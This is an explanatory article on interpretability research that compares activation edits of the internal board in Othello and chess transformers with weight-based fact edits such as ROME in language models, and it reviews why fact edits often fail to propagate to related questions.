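# Editing the Board in Game Transformers and Editing Facts in Language Models: Why One Carries Through and the Other Often Does Not

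## What is edited in each kind of experiment

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Large language models such as the GPT series are transformers trained on text, but transformers can also be trained on other sequences, such as the moves of a board game. Researchers who study how these networks make predictions often run editing experiments, in which they change some of the numbers inside a network and check whether its output changes as it should.

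In a small transformer trained on games of Othello or chess, a researcher can change the network's representation of one square of the board, and the next move it predicts is then usually legal on the changed board. In a language model, a researcher can change one fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The model will usually repeat the new fact when prompted for it directly, but its answers often don't reflect what follows from that fact, and sometimes its answers about other things change as well.

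### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes a series of tokens as input. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a game network called Othello-GPT on Othello transcripts. It has only 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, because four of the board's 64 squares hold discs from the start. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 of them in Othello-GPT).

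The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat as the central pathway through the network. Every layer contains two kinds of block:

- An attention block moves information between positions. In the phrase "a scared, winged creature", attention can bring the two adjectives to the position of "creature", where they help to predict a verb like "fly".
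- An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It combines what attention has gathered and adds associated information. Once "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" have come together at one position, for instance, an MLP block can add "San Francisco".

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

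$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of attention, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of the MLP block. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the predicted next token. Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so what an early layer adds remains available to later ones.

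The difference between a network's weights and its activations matters a good deal for editing. The weights are the parameters that the network learns in training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the vectors that the network computes with those weights as it processes a particular input, so they vary with the input. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish kinds of knowledge in the same way. Training fixes the link between Michael Jordan and basketball in the weights, whereas Othello-GPT works out the state of the board afresh from the moves it is given.

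To find out what a set of activations represents, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that takes an activation vector as input and predicts some property of interest, such as whether square E6 is empty, black or white. The simplest probe is linear. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, which amounts to measuring how far the vector extends in a certain direction. Many researchers think networks represent most features as directions. A network may also represent more features than its vectors have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that when one feature becomes active, it slightly activates the features whose directions overlap with its own.

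### One disc changes colour, and the Eiffel Tower moves to Rome

An activation edit changes a network's activations during a single run and leaves its weights alone. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, so the colour of one disc can determine which moves are legal. Li and colleagues feed Othello-GPT the moves of an unfinished game. Partway through the computation, they adjust the activations at the last move until a probe classifies a chosen disc as black instead of white, but they leave the input moves unchanged. After the run finishes, they compare the network's top predicted next moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

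A weight edit changes the parameters, so it applies to every input the network receives afterwards. The usual target is a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). The edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. In the best-known demonstration, Meng and colleagues changed the tower's location to Rome in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), alters one weight matrix in one MLP block, chosen from the middle layers. Their project page shows that the edit also affects responses to related prompts. The edited model treats the tower as being in Rome when prompted about travel from Berlin, and suggests places in Rome when prompted about nearby sights.

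*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists three traditional tests of a fact edit: success on the prompt used for the edit, success on paraphrases of it, and unchanged answers to unrelated prompts (locality). None of these tests covers propagation, which means updating other answers that should change as a result of the edit. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy.

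The standard way to test propagation is to ask a question that chains several facts together. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, define such a chain as a series of triples in which the object of one is the subject of the next. For example, the triples (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson) and (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson) together answer the two-hop question "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Boris Johnson is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but is not named in the question. If an edit replaces him with Rishi Sunak as head of government, the right answer becomes Sunak's wife, even though no fact about her was edited. The edited fact can come first in the chain, as it does here, or second. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, test both positions by asking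 which country the tallest building in the world is in. In one trial they edit which building is the tallest, and in another they edit the country of the Burj Khalifa.

One result from each side shows the gap. After Li and colleagues edited one square, Othello-GPT made on average 0.12 errors per position, where an error is either an illegal move among its top choices or a legal move missing from them. The null baseline was 2.68 errors, which is the score of the unedited predictions judged against the edited board. Zhong and colleagues used ROME to edit facts in GPT-J. The model then recalled 88.3% of the edited facts, but it correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions that chained two, three or four facts, down from 40.5% before any edit.

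The problem does not seem to be limited to ROME, which dates from 2022, or to GPT-J, a small language model by present standards. *ALOE* (2026), which proposes a new editor, still lists documented faults of current editors, including that edits disturb other facts about the same subject and fail to update the facts that follow from the edited one. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports much the same failure to propagate edits.

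### What it means for a network to use a world model

The Othello network is often said to have a "world model", meaning an internal model of the board that it uses to choose moves. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) try to define this loose term precisely. Their basic idea is that the network's computation passes through a simple representation of the world's state. When that representation has a causal role, editing it changes the output predictably.

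Their definition starts by cutting the network in two. Call the whole network $f$. Its first part, $f_1$, computes activations $z$ from the input, and its second part, $f_2$, computes the output from $z$. The world is whatever produced the input, here a game of Othello in some state $w$. An observation function $\alpha$ turns the state of the world into the input, here the list of moves. The activations contain a world model if some function $g$ can read from them a simplified picture of the world, $\varphi_1(w)$:

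$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w)$$

In Othello the simplified picture is the board, and $g$ is the probe. The researcher must choose both $g$ and $\varphi_1$ from a class of simple functions fixed beforehand. Otherwise, a sufficiently complicated $g$ could reconstruct the board by itself and would tell us little about the network. The definition adds two conditions for a similar reason. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it from the raw input, and "emergent" only if no simple function could read it from the output.

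None of this yet shows that the network uses the picture. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that the board might sit in one part of the activations while $f_2$ looks only at another part. A causal world model therefore has to satisfy a second equation:

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

The function $h$ extracts the aspect of the output being studied, such as which moves the network ranks as legal, and $\varphi_2$ computes the same aspect from the simplified picture alone. In Othello, $\varphi_2$ applies the rule for legal moves to the board. An activation edit tests this second equation. The researcher replaces $z$ with a vector from which the probe decodes a different board. If the equation still holds, the network's moves will be legal on that board. The paper recommends testing with activations that no real input would produce, because otherwise the match might depend on the inputs.

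Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model causally complete if its picture of the world determines the whole output. They think this is unlikely for a system as broad as ChatGPT. Their example of a partial world model is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive reviews when they held it at one, but the neuron alone does not determine the next character. For general-purpose systems, Li and colleagues speculate that the most one can hope to find is a local world model, which applies only in some range of situations. They also allow the equations to hold approximately, since a real network may combine a world model with rules of thumb.

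The researchers compare a transformer's residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers build up the world model while other layers are already using it. Editing the last token at one layer leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, and attention can bring the old information back from them. A single-layer edit of Othello-GPT had an effect, but repeating the edit over several layers worked better, so controlling a world model may require edits at several layers even if one layer is enough to read it.

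Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, measure how well a network meets the causal condition. They make the same change in the network's activations and in an ordinary program that simulates the environment, then compare the two outputs. They call the degree of agreement editability and distinguish it from decodability, which is how well a probe can read the state.

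By these definitions, the two experiments edit different things. The Othello edit changes the activations passed from $f_1$ to $f_2$ and leaves both functions fixed, whereas ROME changes the network's function by editing its weights. A failed weight edit may therefore mean that the model had no usable representation of the facts, but it could equally mean that the weight change was a poor way to alter one.

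### Where the two experiments differ

The comparison is also awkward because the two set-ups differ in almost every respect. The table compares the Othello edit of Li and colleagues with the ROME edit of GPT-J as Zhong and colleagues tested it. The parameter count for Othello comes from Brodjian and colleagues, who trained networks with the same number of layers and width.

| | Editing a disc | Editing a fact |
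|---|---|---|
| Size of model | About 25 million parameters | About 6 billion parameters |
| Target of the edit | Activations at the last move, over several layers | Weights of one MLP block |
| Duration | One run | Every later input, until someone reverses the edit |
| Source of the information | The moves in the prompt | The text seen in training |
| Domain | 64 squares and known rules | Open text, with no full list of what follows from a fact |
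| Test | All legal next moves on the edited board, worked out by a program | Selected questions, with answers from chains of facts in the database Wikidata |

GPT-J is about 240 times the size of the Othello network, but size is only one of the six differences in the table. We cannot tell from a direct comparison of the two headline results which difference is responsible, or whether several are. Finding out requires experiments that change one difference and hold the others fixed, such as activation edits in a language model or weight edits in a small network whose domain has known rules.

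Researchers have at least five explanations to choose from, and they do not exclude one another:

- **Unequal scoring.** The gap may be partly an artefact of the tests, if predicting one legal move is an easier thing to get right than answering a question that chains several facts.
- **Permanence.** A weight edit acts on every later input, including many for which nobody intended it, while an activation edit has only one prediction to affect.
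- **Crowded representations.** A language model has to fit far more features into its vectors than an Othello network does, so a change meant for one feature may disturb others that overlap with it.
- **Non-compositional storage.** A language model may hold a fact in a form that serves certain prompts and that the rest of its computation cannot pick up and combine with other facts.
- **Computed or memorised consequences.** Othello-GPT may work out the legal moves from the board each time, whereas a language model may have memorised "the Eiffel Tower is in France" separately from "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", in which case changing the city would leave the country where it was.

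## Flipping one disc in an Othello model

When an Othello player traps a line of the opponent's discs, those discs flip to that player's colour. A disc can flip several times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the colours on the board. Anyone following the game from the list alone would have to work out every flip in order.

Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, with no rules, no colours and no hint that its 60 tokens stand for squares on a grid. The network has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. Random games make its predictions easy to check. Strategy plays no part in them, so every legal move is equally likely and the best possible prediction gives each one the same probability, as Brodjian and colleagues point out.

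The network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time on games outside its training set, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. For a second version, trained on championship games, the rate was 5.17%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network had simply memorised its games. Othello has four possible opening moves, so they removed a quarter of the game tree by training another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised sequences can't explain the result.

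### One row by hand

From here on, "mine" means a disc of the player about to move, and "yours" means a disc of the opponent. Suppose the squares C4, D4, E4 and F4 hold the following:

*mine, yours, yours, empty*

A disc placed on F4 would trap D4 and E4 against C4, so F4 is a legal move. Now turn over the third disc, on E4:

*mine, yours, mine, empty*

The disc next to F4 is now mine, so a move to F4 would trap nothing along this row, and the row no longer makes F4 legal. The move may still be legal because of another line. A disc can trap others in any of eight directions, and one direction is enough. In symbols, if $b$ gives the content of each square, an empty square $s$ is a legal move when there is a direction $d$ and a number $k \geq 1$ such that

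$$b(s+d) = \dots = b(s+kd) = \text{yours} \quad \text{and} \quad b(s+(k+1)d) = \text{mine}$$

In the first row above, $d$ points left from F4 and $k$ is 2. After the flip, $b(s+d)$ is already "mine", so no value of $k$ works.

The effect depends on which disc changes. Turning over D4 instead of E4 would leave F4 legal, because a disc there would still trap E4. A flip can also create a new move. If E5 is yours and E6 is empty, changing E4 to mine can make E6 legal, because a disc there would trap E5 against E4. To respond correctly to one changed disc, the network therefore has to drop some moves, add others and leave the rest alone. In the test cases of Li and colleagues, the set of legal moves changed by 2.12 squares on average.

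### Editing the board by gradient descent

An edit needs a probe to guide it, and the first probes that Li and colleagues tried did badly. These were linear probes that had to label each square black, white or empty. They were wrong on at least 20% of squares in every layer, which isn't much better than the 27 to 29% error of the same probes on an untrained network. The researchers then gave the probe a hidden layer of its own:

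$$p_\theta(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2\,x))$$

This nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7% of squares at layer 7, but on an untrained network its error stayed above 25%. The difference suggests that the trained network had learned to represent the board in its activations, and that the probe wasn't just computing the board from the moves.

The edit itself goes as follows:

1. Feed the network an unfinished game and compute the activations up to layer 4. From the activation vector $x$ at the last move, the probe decodes a board $B$.
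2. Choose one disc, and define a target board $B'$ that differs from $B$ only in the colour of that disc.
3. Measure the mismatch between the probe's output and $B'$, and shift $x$ a little in the direction that reduces it. Repeat this for a number of steps.
4. Put the altered vector back into the network, compute the next layer, and make the same edit there. Continue in this way to the last layer.
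5. Take the network's $N$ top-ranked moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on $B'$. Count every illegal move among them and every legal move missing from them.

Each shift in step 3 has the form

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how far a set of predicted probabilities is from the right answer, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. Training the probe uses the same loss, but in training the activations stay fixed and the probe's weights change. In the edit, the probe's weights stay fixed and the activations change.

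Li and colleagues ran this procedure on 1,000 positions that can be reached through legal play and 1,000 that can't. The average number of errors fell from the null baseline of 2.68 to 0.12 for the reachable positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for the unreachable ones. Each position's error count is a whole number, so an average of 0.12 means that at most 12% of the reachable positions had any errors.

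The unreachable positions are the harder test because no game in the training data could have led to them, so the network can't have memorized which moves are legal there. The edits worked at least as well on these positions, which is good evidence that the later layers apply something like the rules of Othello to whatever board the activations encode.

One vector holds all 64 squares, so changing it for the sake of one disc could disturb others. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a penalty for any change in the probe's output on the other squares. It made no clear difference. Without the penalty the average error was 0.22 in this experiment, and with various strengths of penalty it ranged from 0.19 to 0.77. (These runs began the edit at layer 5, which the appendix calls the best starting layer, although the main results give layer 4.)

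### Why one edit does not last

Step 4 makes the procedure laborious, since the researcher has to repeat the edit at every layer from the fourth to the eighth. The repetition is needed because the network's own computation can undo the edit. When Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at one layer, the probe decoded the new colour there but the old colour one layer later. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the old colour stopped coming back.

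One possible reason for this is that attention brings back the old information from the unedited vectors at earlier moves. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They hypothesize that later layers may still use what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream, and that later layers may also compensate for a change to earlier ones, an effect known from language models as self-repair.

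The need for repeated edits raises a problem for the claim that the network uses a single internal board, since one edit should be enough if the board is in one place. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss this problem in an appendix to their 2025 paper on world models. Their definition of a world model divides the network in two, and in a transformer the natural dividing point is the set of vectors at all token positions after a given layer. The Othello edit doesn't match this because it changes one token position at several layers instead of all positions at one layer.

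They argue that the conflict is only apparent. One can cut the network after any layer, and probes can decode the board at each cut, though with varying accuracy. The repeated edit is a series of edits at different cuts, each covering only part of its cut. On this account, the board exists in several versions that the layers keep updating, and an edit has to keep them consistent. The account fits the evidence, but the most direct test would be to edit every position at a single layer and see whether that suffices. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think a method for doing this probably exists, but they don't supply one.

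The edit seems to change the model's moves by changing its board, even though the researcher keeps editing activations through the last layer. If the edit controlled the output directly, edits confined to the deepest layers ought to work well, and they don't. Li and colleagues found that such edits change the board that the probe decodes, but too little computation remains for the network to turn the new board into new moves. This fits the two-step account that *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) draws from earlier research, in which the network first updates the board and then predicts moves from it. Starting too early also causes problems, because the first layers haven't yet formed a reliable board.

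In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin found similar limits when replacing the whole board at once. Baldwin retrained the same architecture on 5 million random games, used the inverse of a linear probe to convert a chosen board into an activation vector, and overwrote the residual stream with that vector after a single layer. In roughly 28,000 trials, this worked best after layers 4 and 5. The board mostly reverted to that of the real game after earlier overwrites, while later ones left the stream without information that the network needed to choose moves.

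Baldwin also got good results from flipping individual discs at just one layer, but presents these as examples and gives no average error. In one case, flipping the disc on A1 also flipped the one on B2. The network then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the board Baldwin intended but not on the board the probe decoded after the edit. It isn't clear whether the network mixes the two squares or the probe had picked up a correlation between them.

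### Coding squares as mine or yours

The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the original network, but labelled each disc as mine or yours instead of black or white. Accuracy rose from 90.9% in the earliest activations they probed to 99.6% near the end of the network. Linear probes for black and white never got above 75%.

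A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is. If the network represents "mine" as a direction, it represents the same black disc with that direction after one move and the opposite direction after the next. A linear probe computes one weighted sum for each label, so it can't reverse its answer according to whose turn it is. A probe with a hidden layer can combine whose turn it is with whether the disc is "mine" or "yours", which is why the nonlinear probe succeeded with black and white.

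A probe can be highly accurate even if the network doesn't track flips, because much of the board can be predicted from who placed a disc on which square. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with the accuracy achievable from that information alone. The linear probe for black and white fell below this baseline, with an accuracy of 0.745. The linear probe for mine and yours reached 0.986 and recovered 92% of the accuracy that knowing the flips can add. The network therefore appears to track flips in terms of the player to move.

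The linear code also makes the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues needed no gradient descent. They took the probe's direction for the desired state of the square and added it to the residual stream at each layer:

$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha\,w_{s,c}$$

Here $w_{s,c}$ is the direction for square $s$ being in state $c$ (mine, yours or empty), and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. On 1,000 test cases, flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the gradient method. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors. The training data has no examples of erasing, since an occupied square never becomes empty again in a real game.

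Adding a fixed direction is simpler than using gradient descent with a nonlinear probe, and it is also more convincing. Gradient descent can find a different change for every test case, and a nonlinear probe is powerful enough that it might compute part of the board itself. Both are much less of a concern with a fixed direction. If adding the same vector makes a disc "mine" in one game after another, and the model's predicted legal moves change accordingly each time, the network is very probably using that direction to represent the disc as "mine".

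Nanda and colleagues found another linear feature, which they call "flipped", that marks the discs the latest move has just turned over. To test it, they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, which should make the network predict moves as if that disc had kept its old colour. The average error was 0.486, against a null baseline of 1.686. This edit worked less well than flipping the disc directly, leaving 29% of the baseline errors compared with about 4%. The result is still relevant to propagation because the researchers changed a fact about the last move rather than the disc's colour itself, and most of the consequences followed.

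Baldwin made a similar edit to the feature for whose turn it is, switching the player to move at layer 1. The middle layers then rebuilt the board to suit the new player, though not perfectly. In the example shown, the network gave high probability to nearly the right set of moves, plus two illegal ones.

### One move in one run

The table collects the average errors from the two founding papers.

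| Edit | Positions | Null baseline | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, gradient method (Li and colleagues) | Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, gradient method (Li and colleagues) | Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc, added vector (Nanda and colleagues) | Main test set | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, added vector (Nanda and colleagues) | Main test set | 2.73 | 0.02 |
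| Subtract "flipped" (Nanda and colleagues) | Discs that the last move turned over | 1.686 | 0.486 |
| Edit the board, added vector (Nanda and colleagues) | After move 30 | 1.988 | 0.112 |

Every figure here is for the next move in a single run of the network. The prompt still lists the moves of the real game and the weights haven't changed, so if a researcher added the predicted move to the prompt and ran the network again without an edit, it would compute the original board. The experiments don't show whether an edited disc would last through several more moves and take part in later flips correctly. In the most recent of these studies, Brodjian and colleagues also judge their edits only on the next step.

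Edits to different squares can be combined, at least within one run. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) changed several squares at once by adding the vectors for each, and the errors on 1,000 held-out samples stayed close to zero. They counted every move with a probability above 1% as a prediction, so the network also had to get the number of legal moves right. However, they tried strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 separately for each sample, so their figures are closer to the best achievable result than to what one fixed strength would give.

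Lee and colleagues also tested whether the 192 directions for the board (three possible states for each of 64 squares) are built from shared parts. Their probe has one vector for each square and one for each state, and combines them to form every direction. With 57.5% as many parameters as the ordinary linear probe, it decoded the board with the same 99% accuracy. Edits that kept a square's vector and swapped only the state also led to the right moves. The network seems to represent the board systematically, with "mine" encoded in much the same way on A1 as on E6.

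### The same edit under different rules

If the network represents the board separately from the rules it applies to it, an edit learned in one game should also work in another. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested this in *MetaOthello* by training networks the size of Othello-GPT on pairs of games. Each pair combined 20 million games of ordinary Othello or a variant with 20 million games under different rules.

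Two of their variants change how the board develops. In NoMidFlip, a move turns over only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In DelFlank, a player may move to any square next to a disc of their own colour, and trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The same list of moves can therefore produce different boards under different rules.

The researchers trained separate linear probes for each game on the activations of a mixed network. They then edited the board in one game using the probe from the other, adding the vector at all eight layers. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe. This is not very surprising for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, because their probe directions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). For DelFlank, the similarity to ordinary Othello was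 only about 0.67, but the ordinary Othello probe still worked almost as well as the matching one.

Although the two games share a board in the network, Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit in layers 4 and 5 that tracks which game is in progress. They studied openings that are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. By steering the circuit, a researcher can edit which game the network follows, as well as what is on the board. When the moves so far fit either game, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the network put on moves legal in just one of the games. Steering the circuit one way raised this share to 68%, and steering it the other way cut it to 1%.

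These results strengthen the original finding, because a direction that only triggered certain moves in one game would be unlikely to work in another. But Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, used one architecture, and didn't fully tune the strength of the edits. Their main comparison is between two probes, so it shows how much the games share but not how well board edits work under different rules in general.

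Brodjian and colleagues report less encouraging results on that second point. They trained networks of the same design on ordinary Othello and on three simpler versions. One lets a player move next to any disc of their own colour, one removes flipping, and one does both. Probes could decode the board well in every network, but each simplification made edits less effective, even in a version where the right next move still depends on tracking the full board.

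They argue that a network will compress the game into an editable board only if training for accurate prediction pushes it to do so. In the version that keeps the ordinary rule for placing discs but removes flipping, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its colour. A network can predict moves from which squares are full, so training puts little pressure on it to rely on a separate record of colour that a researcher could change.

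## Removing one piece in a chess model trained on human games

The successful Othello edits all used networks trained on random games. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a network trained on human games is a closer comparison. Li and colleagues did train a copy of Othello-GPT on championship games, but the best nonlinear probe misread 9.4% of its board squares, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, reports that Nanda and colleagues got poor results when they tried their methods on a network trained on human games.

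Karvonen suspected that the network had seen too few games, since the larger of the two championship collections holds only 132,921. Chess is far more popular, so Karvonen switched to it and downloaded 16 million games, about 120 times as many, from Lichess, a public chess site.

### Reading a chess board from text

Karvonen trained two models, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. The smaller is about the size of Othello-GPT. Both receive a game in ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict the next character. Each character is a token, and the vocabulary has 32 tokens. Nothing in the input specifies that "N" stands for a knight or that "f3" is a square.

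The 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and the 8-layer model 99.6%. They also played reasonably well, winning 64% and 46% of their games respectively against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a strong chess program, with a draw counted as half a win. Memorisation can't explain these results, because every game in a random sample of 100 had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn.

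A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece from either side, which gives 13 possible states. Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square at each layer, with one set for white's moves and another for black's, so that the labels again meant "mine" and "yours". The best probes reached 99.6% accuracy in the larger model and 99.1% in the smaller, compared with about 75% in untrained copies. An accuracy of 99.6% per square means about one wrong square in every four boards.

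It matters at which character the board is read. Halfway through "Nf3", the knight's move is incomplete, so there is no definite board to decode. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which uses similar chess models, therefore reads the board only at full stops.

### Deleting the piece that was about to move

A model trained on human chess games concentrates on a few good moves, unlike an Othello network trained on random games, so most changes to the board would make no visible difference. If a researcher deleted a rook in the corner, the model would probably still play a move that is legal with or without the rook. Karvonen gives this as the reason for always deleting the piece the model is about to move in the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*.

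Suppose the model's most likely move takes a white pawn from C2 to C3. Karvonen removes that pawn from a copy of the board, then subtracts the probe's direction for "my pawn on C2" from the residual stream:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,w_{\text{C2, my pawn}}$$

The edit uses the vector method from Othello with the sign reversed. The text of the game stays the same, so it still implies a pawn on C2. Karvonen then samples five moves from the model's probabilities and checks whether each is legal without the pawn. The table gives the percentage of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

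| Model | Legal on the real board | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, unedited | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

In the larger model, the edit raised the share of legal moves from a null baseline of 40.5% to 92.0%. The baseline is low because the unedited model often outputs moves for the removed piece.

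The 85.4% comes from judging the edited model's moves on the real board, which still has the deleted piece. If the edit removes the pawn on C2, a queen on D3 may be able to move there, but on the real board that move is illegal because a player can't capture their own pawn.

Moves like this are the best evidence in the table. A model that only avoided moving the pawn could still score well on the altered board, but nothing would lead it to put another piece on C2. The larger model's moves were legal 6.6 percentage points more often on the altered board than on the real one, so at least 6.6% of them were legal only because the deleted piece was missing. For the smaller model, the figure is at least 8.6%.

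The edit also affected pieces Karvonen had not meant to change. Heat maps of the probe's output show that the pawn on C2 disappeared and the other white pawns became less distinct. If the directions for pawns on different squares overlap, subtracting one would weaken the rest. Karvonen illustrates this with one position and doesn't measure how often it happens, or whether it causes any of the remaining illegal moves. He calls the edit "fairly crude" and leaves open whether the method or the model's representation of the board is at fault.

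Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, obtained much the same result with a 12-layer network trained on 94 million Lichess games. Instead of sampling moves, they added up the probability that the network gave to legal continuations. The edit raised the total for continuations legal on the altered board from 41.0% to 88.8%. They attribute the 41.0% baseline to the network putting about 60% of its probability on its most probable move, which becomes illegal when the piece that would make it is removed.

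They also ran a control that the original experiment lacked, using a random vector of the same length as the edit. The network's first choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time with the random vector, but only 0.05% of the time with the edit. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change and isn't caused by a general disturbance.

In a single demonstration, they also moved pieces rather than deleting them. They shifted two black pawns in the network's representation so that white's pawn on e4 could neither advance nor capture. Before the edit, the network put 75.8% of its probability on a capture by that pawn. After the edit, it put 76% on moving the pawn on d2.

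### Choosing the strength and the layer

If the edit is too weak, the model keeps making the same illegal moves, and if it is too strong, the model produces random characters. Karvonen tried a range of strengths and layers, though not exhaustively, and reports the best result for each model. The best result for the 8-layer model came from editing four consecutive layers in the second half of the network. For the 16-layer model, it came from editing every other layer across the middle, at a somewhat greater strength.

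Adding the vector for an empty square made the results worse, and so did using gradient descent. Karvonen also set the strength separately for each position so that the probe's output reached a fixed target, but this did 1 to 2 percentage points worse than a constant strength. When he searched many strengths for each move and kept any that worked, the model made legal moves about 98% of the time. That figure is an upper bound, because the search uses the outcome to choose the edit.

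Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, help to explain why a single strength falls short. They varied the strength of the same kind of deletion over the first 25 moves of 500 games. With a suitable strength the edit succeeded 92% of the time, but the suitable range was narrow and moved as the game went on. Its centre at move $x$ was close to

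$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^{-x}$$

where 1 stands for a change as large as the normalised activation vector itself. The best strength thus falls quickly over the first few moves and then settles near 0.3. Davis and Sukthankar conjecture that the range narrows because later activations carry more detailed information, which a large edit can overwrite.

The choice of layer mattered even more when Karvonen edited only one. In the 8-layer model, 7.7% of moves were legal after an edit at the first layer, 85.5% at the fifth and 42.5% at the last. The unedited model made legal moves 41.0% of the time, so editing the first layer greatly lowered the rate and editing the last barely changed it. Very late edits failed in Othello too.

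The single-layer peak of 85.5% is close to the 90.4% the same model reached with edits at four layers. Single-layer edits were less reliable in Othello, where Li and colleagues edited only at the last move and the old disc tended to come back. If the chess edit acted on every character, attention would have less of the old board to bring back, but Karvonen doesn't specify where in the text the edit applies. A separate edit to playing strength did act on every character.

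### Whether the Othello network had too few games

The chess result shows that a network can learn an editable representation of the board from human games. It doesn't show that a shortage of data caused the earlier attempt with Othello to fail, because Karvonen switched from Othello to chess and also changed the number of training games.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, come closer to separating the two. They trained seven kinds of language model on human and random Othello games in various quantities, and tested each on the same kind of game it had learned from. These are the percentages of illegal moves for GPT-2 trained from scratch:

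| Number of training games | Human games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| About 120,000 (all the human games) | 5.6% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% |
| 2 million | – | 10.4% |
| About 20 million | – | Below 0.1% |

When trained on 20,000 games, all seven models made fewer illegal moves with human games than with random ones. GPT-2 still had an error rate above 10% after 2 million random games, and the near-perfect results appeared only with the full set. Human Othello games are therefore not worse training data than the same number of random games, and the championship network had a small fraction of the data that the successful one needed. This supports Karvonen's explanation only indirectly, because Yuan and Søgaard measured legal moves and did not edit the board. A direct test would be to train Othello-GPT on about 100,000 random games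 and try to flip a disc.

The scoring method may also have made the championship network look worse. A network trained on expert games gives low probability to bad moves even when they are legal, so it would lose points on the Othello score however well the edit worked. Karvonen's score avoids this problem because it checks only the moves the model chooses.

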